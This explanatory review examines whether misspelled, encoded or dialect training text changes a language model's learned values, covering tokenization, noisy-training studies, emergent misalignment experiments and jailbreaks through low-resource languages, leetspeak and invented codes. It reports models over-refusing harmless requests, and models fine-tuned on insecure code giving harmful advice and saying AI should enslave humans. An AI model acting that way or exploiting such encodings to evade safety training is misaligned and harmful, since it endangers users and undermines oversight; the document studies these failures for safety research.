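# Whether misspelled, encoded or dialect training text changes the values a language model learns

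## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by adjusting billions of internal numbers to fit a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse requests that would help someone do harm. Here, its learned values are whatever it reliably favours or refuses after this training. The term describes only behaviour (refusals, stated preferences, answers to open questions), not inner experience.

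Models learn these values from text, which people may write with typos, in dialect, in other languages or in playful codes. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, point out that second-language speakers of English outnumber native speakers, and that errors typically affect 10 to 20% of the tokens in collections of learners' writing. Tokens are the pieces, often parts of words, into which software splits a model's input. The question is whether two copies of a model end up with the same values when a developer teaches them the same lesson, one in clean prose and the other in misspelled prose.

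### One sentence in four spellings

| Form | Sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | Please return the library books before Friday. |
| Typos | Plese retrun the libary books befroe Friday. |
| Leetspeak (digits for letters) | Pl3453 r37urn 7h3 l1br4ry b00k5 b3f0r3 Fr1d4y. |
| Respelled by sound | Pleez riturn thuh lybrary buks bifor Fryday. |

A patient reader can find the same request and deadline in every line, because the words and their order are the same. The letters differ, which changes the tokens the model receives. The odd spellings may also suggest what sort of person is writing, and a model could learn that association along with what the text is meant to teach.

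The last three lines are examples of orthographic distortion, a change in how words are written that leaves the intended meaning recoverable. A small change can easily lose that meaning. Replacing "before" with "after" makes only one word wrong, as many typos do, but the reader can no longer recover the deadline. Marcuzzi and colleagues found a related problem when they put four kinds of learner error into test questions. On their pronoun test, wrong prepositions raised gender bias more than wrong articles, verbs or spellings did. In general, the errors that hurt comprehension most also raised bias most (a correlation of 0.76). An experimenter who wants to change only the form therefore has to check that the meaning is still recoverable.

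Surface form is how a text is written, as opposed to what it says. It includes spelling, script, language, dialect, style and layout. Dialects and other languages, such as German and Hausa, are full systems with their own rules, so their differences from standard English are not errors. African American English, for instance, has rules that standard English lacks: "she be working" describes a habit, while "she working" describes what she is doing now. A translator can put roughly the same content into a different dialect or language, which lets an experimenter vary the form while keeping what the text teaches about the same. The match is never exact, because translation always loses or adds something.

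### How a model acquires values, and how researchers measure them

Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, and picks up grammar, facts and many attitudes. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. Quanta Magazine (2025) described one fine-tuning set that had drastic effects as minuscule compared with the pretraining data. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), fine-tuning on expert demonstrations usually comes before training on paired comparisons.

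The last two stages can teach different parts of one value. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a major West African language, and concluded that models learn how to refuse from fine-tuning and when to refuse from preference training. Fine-tuning alone on the best data made refusals more fluent, but the model also refused 40.5% of harmless requests. Adding preference training cut that to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful request. However, it also made the refusals much less fluent, and raters would have found low-quality Hausa in about 95% of them.

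Those figures also show why a refusal test needs both harmful and harmless requests. The usual measure is the unsafe-answer rate (called the attack success rate in papers), which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on this measure, and only a test with harmless requests shows that it refuses those too.

Refusals leave out much of what people mean by values, so researchers also ask models open questions and grade the replies. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues asked each of their models "What are your goals?" 300 times. There are too many replies to grade by hand, so a second language model, called a judge, grades them using written instructions. Judges make strange mistakes. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' judge marked "retiring to a small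 cottage on a lake" as misaligned, so they added a category for harmless, human-like goals.

Misspelled training text poses a worse problem, because one of the judge prompts in the same paper instructs the judge to label heavily misspelled answers incoherent and allows at most one or two mistakes. This rule is sensible for ordinary models, but a model trained on misspelled answers will probably misspell its own, and the judge would then discard the answers the experimenter wants to count. Correcting the spelling before grading would avoid this, provided the corrections did not change the meaning.

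Incoherence may also raise misalignment scores. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned models on human-written data, some of it malicious and some benign, and found that misalignment scores rose together with incoherence. Models trained on the malicious data scored only slightly worse than those trained on the benign data. A bad score after training on messy text may therefore reflect incoherence more than a change in values.

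### The emergent misalignment experiment

The best-known evidence that a narrow set of examples can shift a model's values broadly comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues' *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for ordinary code, and the answer supplies code with a security hole and no warning. In one example, the code copies a file as requested and then gives every user of the computer full access to the copy.

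The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding requests. The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The rate reached about 50% with GPT-4.1, a later model, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

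Three comparison models help to locate the cause.

- The first learned from 6,000 matching tasks with secure code, and did not show the effect. Training on code as such is not to blame.
- The second learned to comply with harmful requests. It complied, but it did not show the same broad misalignment, whereas the insecure-code models mostly went on refusing explicit harmful requests. A refusal test alone would have missed most of what had happened to them.
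- The third learned from the same insecure code, except that the user now asked for insecure code, for a class on security for example. The broad misalignment did not appear.

That third comparison is the most relevant to written form. The answers were identical, but the model learned something different from them because the surrounding text had changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content. But the added request had its own meaning, and a typo has far less, so the result shows only that models can learn different things from identical answers.

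The insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when the researchers asked the same open questions but required answers formatted as Python code. Some models that had looked fine in prose also gave misaligned answers in this format. The researchers also trained models to misbehave only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word.

The published *Peer Review File* contains some fair complaints. One referee objected to the small number of test questions (eight, plus 48 registered in advance), the reliance on GPT-4o as judge, and the low rates on the registered questions, which were around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The same referee thought the word "emergent" was hype. The complaint about measurement still stands, but the complaint about scope is now the weakest because other groups have produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sports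 advice, at rates of up to 40%.

### Four outcomes and a ratio

Suppose a model learns a lesson, good or bad, from text in one form, and researchers then test it in another. Broadly, four things can happen. The lesson may transfer fully, so that the model behaves the same way in both forms. It may transfer weakly, changing the model's behavior in the same direction but by less. It may stay tied to the original form, so that the spelling or dialect acts as a trigger and researchers who test only in clean prose will not detect it. Or the model may learn a different lesson. For example, a model trained on honest advice in leetspeak might pick up the manners of an internet forum but learn little about honesty.

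For the first three, a single number is handy. The transfer ratio, which is a convenience for comparing experiments and not a standard statistic, is

transfer ratio = change in behaviour in the new form ÷ change in behaviour in the form used for training.

In an invented example, a model gives bad answers to 2% of questions in either form before training. After training on bad examples in one form, it gives bad answers to 20% of questions in that form and 11% in the other. The rates rose by 18 and 9 percentage points, so the ratio is 9/18 = 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that the change transferred almost fully to the other form, and a ratio near 0 means that it was mostly limited to the trained form.

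The ratio depends on the starting rates as well as the final ones. If the untrained model already gave 8% bad answers in the new form, and the other figures stayed the same, the change in that form would be 3 points and the ratio would fall to 3/18, or about 0.17. An experimenter who measured only the finished model would miss this difference, because the final rates are the same in both cases.

The measured result also depends on the judge. In *Position*, which argues for stronger evidence in misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) graded identical answers under different judge settings and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. That range is as large as the nine-point change in the first example, so a ratio is meaningful only if the same judge, with the same settings, grades both forms fairly.

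No ratio will detect the fourth outcome, a change in the lesson itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two models with the same rate of bad answers can be misaligned in different ways, and it counts a change as emergent misalignment only if the change reflects altered behaviour and not lost ability. Detecting the fourth outcome requires looking at what kind of bad (or good) answers the model gives.

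### Distorted prompts and distorted training text

The question is whether misspelled training text changes what a model learns. This is easy to confuse with whether a misspelled prompt changes how a finished model behaves. There is far more evidence on the effect of misspelled prompts.

Marcuzzi and colleagues put learner errors into standard bias tests for five models that were already trained. In one test, WinoBias, a model must identify which of two people a pronoun refers to, and bias is measured as the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit a gender stereotype and sentences that contradict it. With errors in 30% of the tokens, the gap grew from 16.0 points to 22.2 for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, and from 6.7 to 12.2 for the largest Qwen model. Accuracy fell mainly on sentences that contradict the stereotype. The models had not learned new prejudices, because they received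 no further training. The errors made the sentences harder for them to interpret, so they relied more on associations they had already learned. Results for race and religion were weaker and less consistent.

Answering the second question requires at least two training runs with the same content but different spelling, and tests of both models on clean and distorted prompts. One run must use clean text, because further training can shift a model's behaviour whatever the spelling. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), a study of training on junk social-media posts, a safety risk score rose from 61.4 to 68 in one control group and to 83.8 in another, although neither group was trained on junk. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that 4.5 to 5.9% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless text with odd subject matter.

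As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained matched models on original and misspelled versions of the same value-teaching texts, then compared the models' values. Existing studies come close in different ways.

Training on misspellings is an old technique. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, lists work in which adding artificial noise to the training text helped translation systems handle real errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) is closer to this question. It tested three small or older models that learned sentiment classification, question answering and translation from damaged data. For one Qwen model at the highest noise level, typos in the reviews barely changed sentiment accuracy (94.2%, compared with 94.4% for clean reviews), but wrong labels reduced it to 57.7%. This is a weak reason to expect values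 to survive bad spelling, because the study measured task scores, and the typos were only in the texts the models read, never in the answers they learned to write.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) varied the wording of documents used to implant false facts in a model. Replacing technical language with lay language somewhat weakened the model's belief in those facts on some tests. This result concerns factual beliefs and plain wording, not values or misspelling. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used harmful lessons, but varied the format of the prompts rather than the spelling.

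Marcuzzi and colleagues ran the cleanest matched comparison. They fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a pronoun task with identical target answers, using clean prompts for one copy and prompts full of learner errors for the other. On a question-answering test of gender bias, errors in the prompt made the original model and the clean-trained copy more biased, while the error-trained copy held steady. On WinoBias, errors still made the error-trained copy more biased, but by less. So the spelling of training text can change a socially important behaviour even when the answers stay the same. But this evidence comes from one model, and because the training task was about reading pronouns, the most likely explanation is that the error-trained copy became better at reading text with errors, not that it learned better values.

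O'Brien and colleagues built training data that suits this question. They took 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives harmful medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, and made four more versions by rewriting only the assistant's answers in German, in capitals, in Shakespearean English and in rhyming verse. The capitals version changes only the spelling convention, while the verse version also changes the content slightly (its cryptocurrency tip urges the user to seize the chance, which the original does not). They were testing a method for confining bad behaviour to a marked context, and they report misalignment as an average over the five versions. Without the method, a comparison model gave harmful advice 49% of the time and averaged 41% on the broader tests. Readers cannot tell from these averages whether the model trained on bad advice in capitals turned out better or worse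 than the one trained on it in ordinary type.

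## How a model reads misspelled and encoded text

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each one with its number on that list. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, uses a list of about 50,000 tokens. Developers build the list from letter sequences that are frequent in ordinary text, so most common words have their own entry, while the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces.

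A typo usually knocks a common word off the list. In an example from Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025), in *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts*, "apple" is one token, but "applle" becomes three: "app", "l" and "le". A person may not even notice the extra letter. The model, however, no longer receives the number for "apple". It receives three other numbers, which it has mostly met in words that have nothing to do with fruit. GPT-2's tokenizer does similar things to other words:

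| Change | Standard spelling | Altered spelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra letter | View: "View" | Viiew: "Vi", "iew" |
| Missing letter | Musicians: "Mus", "icians" | Musicins: "Music", "ins" |
| Wrong letter | usually: "usually" | usuylly: "us", "uy", "lly" |
| Swapped letters | recorded: "recorded" | cerorded: "cer", "ord", "ed" |
| Stray capital | unbiased: "un", "biased" | unbiAsed: "un", "bi", "As", "ed" |

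The misspelling "musicins" gives the model a more helpful first token than "musicians" does, so the number of wrong letters is a poor guide to how badly a typo disrupts the input.

A tokenizer can split even correctly spelled words into meaningless pieces. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. So a model has to process such fragments even in well-edited text, which is probably why it can read typos at all.

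### From pieces back to words

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the vector. A feed-forward network, made of thousands of simple units called neurons, then transforms each token's vector separately.

Researchers call it "detokenization" when a model's early layers join pieces into words. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) tested for this by splitting words that normally have a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". The vector at "ts" came to resemble the vector for "cats", as would be expected if the model rebuilds the word. The paper also used typos to break up words, and again looked for the original word in the model's inner vectors. *Token Erasure* found that in the early layers of two Llama models, the vector at a word's last piece loses information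 about the separate pieces, as would be expected if a representation of the whole word were replacing them.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) breaks the process into two steps. Attention first writes a signal from a word's earlier pieces into the position of the last one, and the feed-forward network then combines that signal with the last piece's vector. The experiments covered only words that the tokenizer stores as single tokens and that the researchers split artificially. It is still unknown whether the same two steps handle rare words, technical terms and names.

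### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that deal with typos in running text. The models had to name a word from its dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". The researchers kept only definitions that each model could already solve, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words, producing inputs such as "a youneg s5wan".

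A neuron might respond to such an input only because the typo has split a word into more tokens. To rule this out, Tsuji and colleagues made a control version with correct spelling but the same number of pieces ("y" and "oung" for "young"). Each neuron's score was

typo score = average activity on typos − the larger of (average activity on clean text, average activity on split text).

They labelled the top 0.5% "typo neurons". In Google's Gemma 2 models, many of these lie in the early layers, where detokenization happens. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, many lie in the last layers, which turn the model's inner representations back into tokens. In all the models, many typo neurons also lie in the middle layers, which draw on the wider context.

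Switching these neurons off lowered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2's accuracy from 86% to 73% on definitions with one typo each, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. However, accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%. In all three sizes of Gemma 2, accuracy fell at least as much on clean text as on misspelled text, which makes a dedicated repair mechanism seem unlikely. Models probably handle typos with the same neurons they use for grammar and word structure generally, an interpretation that Tsuji and colleagues partly share.

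The evidence for attention heads is weaker. The heads that changed most in response to typos ("typo heads") spread their attention more widely over the context, much as a reader might use nearby words to guess a smudged one. Switching off three of them in the smallest Gemma cut accuracy on typos to 75%, compared with 80% for three random heads. But in the two larger models, removing random heads did more harm than removing typo heads. The method also cannot distinguish a neuron that repairs a typo from one that the typo has disrupted. In the smallest Gemma, some of the strongest responses in the middle layers came when the model got the answer wrong.

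### Why larger models tolerate more typos

With one typo per definition, Gemma 2 got 86% right at 2 billion parameters, 93% at 9 billion and 95% at 27 billion. Kojima and colleagues saw a similar trend when they asked models to sort news items by topic with about half the words misspelled. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, dropped from 66.4% to 47.5%. Llama 3, with 8 billion, dropped only from 83.3% to 78.5%, but it is much newer, so size is not the only difference.

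One proposed explanation is that web text is full of typos, and a larger model has the capacity to learn which misspelling goes with which word. It can learn this without being explicitly taught, because misspelled words appear in the same contexts as the correct ones.

If that is right, models should cope better with the mistakes people make than with random ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) partly tests this. Its program, MulTypo, imitates slips on a real keyboard by hitting neighbouring keys and by swapping letters only when different hands type them. At 70 typos per 100 words, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 61.9 on a reading test with MulTypo's errors and 56.2 with random ones, as the explanation predicts. But it scored only 52.7 with real corrections taken from Wikipedia's edit history.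 Some of those edits swap one word for another with a different meaning, which may account for the lower score, so the evidence leans towards the explanation but does not settle it.

### How much meaning gets lost

Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to add typos to tests of 18 open models in 12 languages. The damage depended heavily on the task. When the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, 10 typos per 100 words left the Qwen models' scores nearly unchanged. On school-level arithmetic problems, 70 typos per 100 words lowered the same models' accuracy from about 40% to about 27%. MulTypo never alters numbers, so the drop must have come from misreading the words.

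Those two results come from very different amounts of noise, and noise also lowers classification scores. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma scored 55.8 on the classification test with 10 typos per 100 words and 43.2 with 70. Guessing would score about 33, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

In two of the three families, larger models lost less of their score to noise. At the lightest noise level, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% and the largest lost 3.7%, and the OLMo models showed a similar pattern. In the Qwen family, the small and large models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost more. The loss also varied by language, with Qwen losing 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions raised their scores, but neither that nor showing them more worked examples in the prompt made them more robust to noise.

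Korean is a harder case because its letters combine into syllable blocks, so a typo inside a block can produce another valid syllable or break the block into loose letters. For example, dropping one letter turns *gamgi* ("a cold") into *gagi* ("going"), which is also a correctly spelled word. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) added such errors to 35,030 exam questions, changing 5 to 25% of the syllables but leaving the answer options unchanged. Accuracy fell steadily as the errors increased, by up to 10 points for LG's 7.8-billion-parameter EXAONE and 7 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen.

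Larger models were not reliably more robust here. When Lee and Lee swapped letters within syllables, the larger EXAONE model lost more accuracy than the 2.4-billion-parameter version. Two much more capable systems, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite from 2026 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen, also lost accuracy. Deleting the spaces between words, which a human reader would find very annoying, hardly affected any of the models. How easily people can read a distorted text is therefore an unreliable test of whether a model can follow it. Neither Zhao's team nor Lee and Lee tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well lose less accuracy.

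Correcting the text before a model reads it can change the meaning. When Lee and Lee ran a Korean grammar corrector on a badly corrupted question about accounting information, it returned a fluent question about information in general. The same could happen when an experimenter corrects a model's misspelled answers before a judge model grades them.

Lee and Lee trained a simple classifier to tell clean questions from misspelled ones using only the model's internal vector at the question's last token. On kinds of typo absent from its training data, the classifier's average score ranged from 0.905 to 0.943 across the four models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with only 5% of syllables altered, it scored about 0.8. The typos also shifted the vectors in much the same direction whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. So a model can interpret a misspelled question correctly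 and still carry a separate signal that the spelling was bad. Further training could, in principle, link a behaviour to that signal.

### Noise in the training text

All these results come from models that had already been trained. For training on bad text, it is easy to read too much into the most reassuring result. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models of the GPT-2 design on web text mixed with random tokens and measured their loss, the standard score for how badly a model predicts the next token, on clean text. Loss rose by 0.2% with 5% random tokens and by about 1% with 20%. On four text-classification tests, the model trained with 20% noise averaged 71.3%, and the one trained without noise averaged 71.2%.

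The reason is partly that random tokens are so hard to predict that learning them hardly pays. Let α be the share of noise in the training data, and let *p*c and *p*n be the probabilities that the model typically gives to the correct next token in clean text and in noise. Suppose that the model can raise *p*n by ε/*k* if it gives up ε of *p*c, where *k* is large. Its average loss is then

loss = −α log(*p*n + ε/*k*) − (1 − α) log(*p*c − ε).

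For a small ε, the trade lowers the loss only if α is greater than *k p*n / (*p*c + *k p*n). With invented values of 0.05 for *p*c and 0.1 for *k p*n, the threshold for α is 0.1/0.15, so fitting the noise would lower the loss only if noise made up more than two thirds of the data.

The argument assumes that clean text and noise never overlap, so the context always shows which one the model is reading. Misspelled prose violates this assumption, because most of its words and all of its intended meaning also occur in clean prose. Random tokens also contain nothing to learn, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn from the good 80% of its data when the rest is useless. It doesn't measure how much a model could learn from meaningful sentences that are misspelled.

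Kojima and colleagues continued the pretraining of finished models on web pages with inserted, missing, wrong and swapped letters. Llama 3, trained only to predict the next token of this noisy text, fell from 83.3% to 4.3% accuracy on clean news items. That is far below chance, so it had probably stopped giving valid labels. But the same training on clean text also lowered its accuracy by 14 points, which the researchers attribute to small training batches. GPT-2 XL did only slightly worse after noisy text than after clean text (52.5% and 54.1%). Llama 3's drop is therefore weak evidence about the effect of misspelling itself.

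Their own method worked much better. The original model reads clean text while the copy being trained reads a noisy version of it, and training pushes the copy's predictions towards the original's. Only the undamaged words count as targets, so the copy learns to read typos without learning to write them. Llama 3's accuracy on misspelled news rose from 78.5% to 82.1%, and its accuracy on clean news held steady. The share of real typo-ridden passages that Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fully corrected rose from 41.7% to 60.5%. A developer who wanted spelling to affect a model less could start with this method, although the experiment didn't measure values.

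### Noisy instructions, clean answers

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, came closer to doing so. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on 122,806 instructions with answers, after damaging anywhere from none to all of the instructions. They used six kinds of damage in equal shares: removing small words such as "the", shuffling words, deleting words, replacing words, inserting extra words, and misspelling a quarter of the words.

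Accuracy barely fell and sometimes improved. On a broad knowledge test with clean questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.6% after training on fully damaged instructions and 78.1% after training on clean ones. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the noise stops a model from relying on the exact wording of its instructions.

They also measured toxicity and truthfulness, always with clean prompts. ToxiGen uses prompts meant to elicit hate speech from a model. TruthfulQA uses questions that invite popular misconceptions and measures whether the answers are both true and informative. Models trained on damaged instructions mostly scored slightly better. The exceptions were the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, which was less toxic after training on clean instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, which was most truthful before any fine-tuning.

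In follow-up runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, shuffling a quarter of the words in every instruction of the Dolly training set raised the truthfulness score from 32.8% to 36.2% and cut toxic output from 87.4% to 84.0%. With the GPT4-Alpaca training set, truthfulness was 60.2% with clean instructions and between 58.5% and 61.3% with shuffled ones. The content of the examples seems to have mattered far more than how tidily the instructions were worded, since the choice of training set changed truthfulness by 27 points and shuffling changed it by less than four.

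This gives some support to the idea that values survive bad spelling, but only indirectly. The researchers never tested misspelling by itself, and they left intact the answers and any text that came with the instruction, such as a paragraph to summarise. The model could often work out the task from these, and any lesson about honesty or decency would have been in the intact answers.

### Distorted answers

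In *Can Small Language Models Learn, Unlearn, and Retain Noise Patterns?*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2024) distorted the answers instead. They fine-tuned four small models on about 11,000 clean questions and answers, then on the same questions with answers in reversed word order, in reversed letters, or in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet. To grade the models, they undid the distortion and had another model check the content. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to new questions. The last row shows the models after they were trained on reversed letters and then on clean answers again.

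| Latest training | Olmo 1B | Qwen1.5 1.8B | Gemma1.1 2B | Phi2 2.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean answers | 72.2 | 82.3 | 89.1 | 95.7 |
| Reversed words | 43.1 | 59.9 | 69.7 | 61.5 |
| Romanized Hindi | 18.7 | 25.7 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| Reversed letters | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Clean answers again | 65.2 | 79.7 | 85.9 | 90.7 |

The models performed fairly well when the word order was reversed, which leaves the tokens mostly intact. Their accuracy fell almost to zero when the letters were reversed, because that destroys the tokens. About 40% of the answers from Olmo and Qwen were still grammatical English once the graders had restored the letter order, so these models had learned to write in reversed letters but could no longer give the right content. Olmo could answer 68% of a sample of its own training questions in reversed letters, which shows that it had memorised examples it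 could not generalise from.

How well a model learns romanized Hindi depends heavily on its earlier training. Gemma did best, probably because its pretraining data included many languages. Phi2, which Microsoft trained largely on textbook-style English, kept answering in English. If the Hindi training answers had contained a safety lesson, a researcher could easily have mistaken Phi2's failure to learn romanized Hindi for resistance to the lesson.

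A further round of clean training restored most of the lost accuracy. Scaria and colleagues conclude that the models had forgotten the noise, because even with five examples of an old pattern in the prompt, they now reproduced it less than 4% of the time. But before any noisy training, models with only clean fine-tuning could follow five examples of reversed word order 31 to 75% of the time. If the models had simply forgotten the noise, they should have returned to that level. They ended far below it, perhaps because the last round of clean training had taught them to answer in plain English whatever the examples looked like. Good behaviour after clean retraining is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost what it learned in another form.

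### The need for a comprehension check

A model can learn a value from distorted text only as far as it understands the text. If training on advice about honesty written in leetspeak doesn't make a model more honest, the final test scores will look the same whether the model understood the advice but its values didn't change, or it couldn't read the advice.

Before the value training begins, an experimenter can test whether the model understands the training texts by asking it plain questions whose answers appear only in the distorted text, and requiring immediate answers. Lee and Lee found that models answered more misspelled questions correctly when they could first reason step by step (one model's score on questions with swapped letters rose from 46.2% to 52.1%). Ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed text gives a model no chance to reason this way, so a test that allows reasoning may overstate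 what it can absorb. Where the answers are distorted too, the experimenter also needs to test the model's writing, because Scaria and colleagues' models could produce fluent reversed English with the wrong content.

The check would be more precise if the model were also taught neutral facts in the same spelling. Suppose a model learns 80% of a set of new facts from clean text but only 40% from leetspeak, and honesty training is also half as effective in leetspeak. Poor reading would be enough to explain the weaker effect on honesty. If the model instead learned almost as many facts from leetspeak as from clean text, but honesty training was still less effective, the spelling would be affecting how the model learns values in particular.

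## Whether safe behaviour carries over to other codes, languages and dialects

Developers mostly use ordinary English to teach models to refuse harmful requests, after pretraining has taught the models to read many other languages, dialects and codes. Safety training therefore offers a good deal of evidence on whether a value taught in one written form carries over to others, although it wasn't designed to study spelling.

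Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model can follow instructions in some form of text but its safety training does not extend to that form. They attribute the gap to pretraining data being far larger and more varied than safety training data. A model may learn a code or a minor language from the web without ever seeing a refusal in it. They found, for instance, that GPT-4 and Claude models from early 2023 refused some harmful requests in plain English but answered the same requests when they were encoded.

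Wei and colleagues contrast mismatched generalization with competing objectives, where a prompt in ordinary English puts the model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to be safe. Only mismatched generalization concerns written form, although many tests mix the two. They also argue that building larger models won't solve the problem and may make it worse, because a more capable model can read more forms of text. Safety training would have to expand along with the model's abilities.

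### Comprehension and refusal

A model that can't read a request can't answer it either, so a failure to understand can look like good behaviour. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, gave GPT-4 520 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into 12 other languages. Some were low-resource languages, meaning that little digital text exists in them. The researchers sorted the replies into unsafe answers, refusals and unclear replies. Here are the results for six of the languages, in percent, with a last column calculated from the others:

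| Language | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Unclear replies | Refusals among clear replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 99 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 86 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 51 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 24 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 14 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 53 |

The paper's headline figure of 79% is higher than any of these because a request counts as answered if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of the four low-resource languages.

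Many of the unclear replies came from poor comprehension. GPT-4 sometimes repeated itself until the text became nonsense, or took a request for a computer script as a request for a stage play. Let *u* be the share of requests that get a clear reply, and *r* the share of those clear replies that are refusals. Then

unsafe-answer rate = *u* × (1 − *r*).

For Zulu this gives 0.70 × 0.76 = 0.53. The rate for Hmong is much lower, at 29%, only because GPT-4 gave so few clear replies. When it did reply clearly in Hmong, it refused even less often than in Zulu. If it had understood Hmong as well as Zulu, and still refused the same share of the Hmong prompts it understood, its unsafe-answer rate in Hmong would have been about 61%.

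Unsafe answers may therefore be most common when a model's comprehension is middling. A model that can't understand a request at all won't give an unsafe answer, and one that understands it fully and has had good safety training rarely will. In between, a model may understand a request well enough to help but not well enough for its refusals to work. This is only a tendency, since GPT-4 gave about as many clear replies in Guarani as in Hmong, but far more of the Guarani replies were refusals. "Unclear" replies are also an imperfect measure of how often GPT-4 failed to understand, because they include cases where it translated a request into English instead of answering it, which takes some understanding.

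Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes the same problem in Tiny Aya, a family of small multilingual models. A volunteer team wrote harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian in one sentence, as many bilingual people do. The original model refused only 66% of the prompts. In about 30% of cases it was confused and replied in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise, or wrote something incoherent. A test with only two categories, safe and unsafe, would have counted these confused replies as safe and rated the model 96% safe. The team points out that as models improve, the confused replies will become either refusals or unsafe answers, and that nobody can yet predict which.

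A safety test that uses misspelled text needs the same third category. Without it, a model that reads heavily misspelled text poorly could score better than one that reads it easily.

### Codes and invented writing schemes

Safe behaviour can also fail to carry over to leetspeak. *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking* tested models from 2024 and found that GPT-4o answered most harmful requests in leetspeak, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of them. The prompts also pressed the models to comply, so competing objectives probably explain part of this result. The difference between the two models suggests that much depends on how a developer has trained the model, and not just on the form of writing.

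A training experiment in the same paper bears more directly on misspelled training text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B to refuse harmful requests in one invented writing scheme. Its unsafe-answer rate fell to between 0 and 3% in that scheme, but the refusals mostly did not carry over to the other schemes, where the rate was still 23 to 75%. The model could evidently read those schemes, since it answered questions in them.

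The training data may explain this result. Every harmful example was in the chosen scheme and paired with a refusal, while the harmless examples seem to have been in ordinary text. The easiest thing for the model to learn was therefore to refuse any request that looked like that scheme, whatever its purpose. Testing the model on harmless requests in the trained scheme would show whether it had learned this shortcut. The paper also doesn't report the same model's unsafe-answer rates before training, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio, and some weak transfer may have gone unnoticed. Still, the result is a reason for caution about teaching a value in a single odd spelling, because if the spelling perfectly predicts the right answer, training does little to make the model learn anything else.

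### The language gap in 2026

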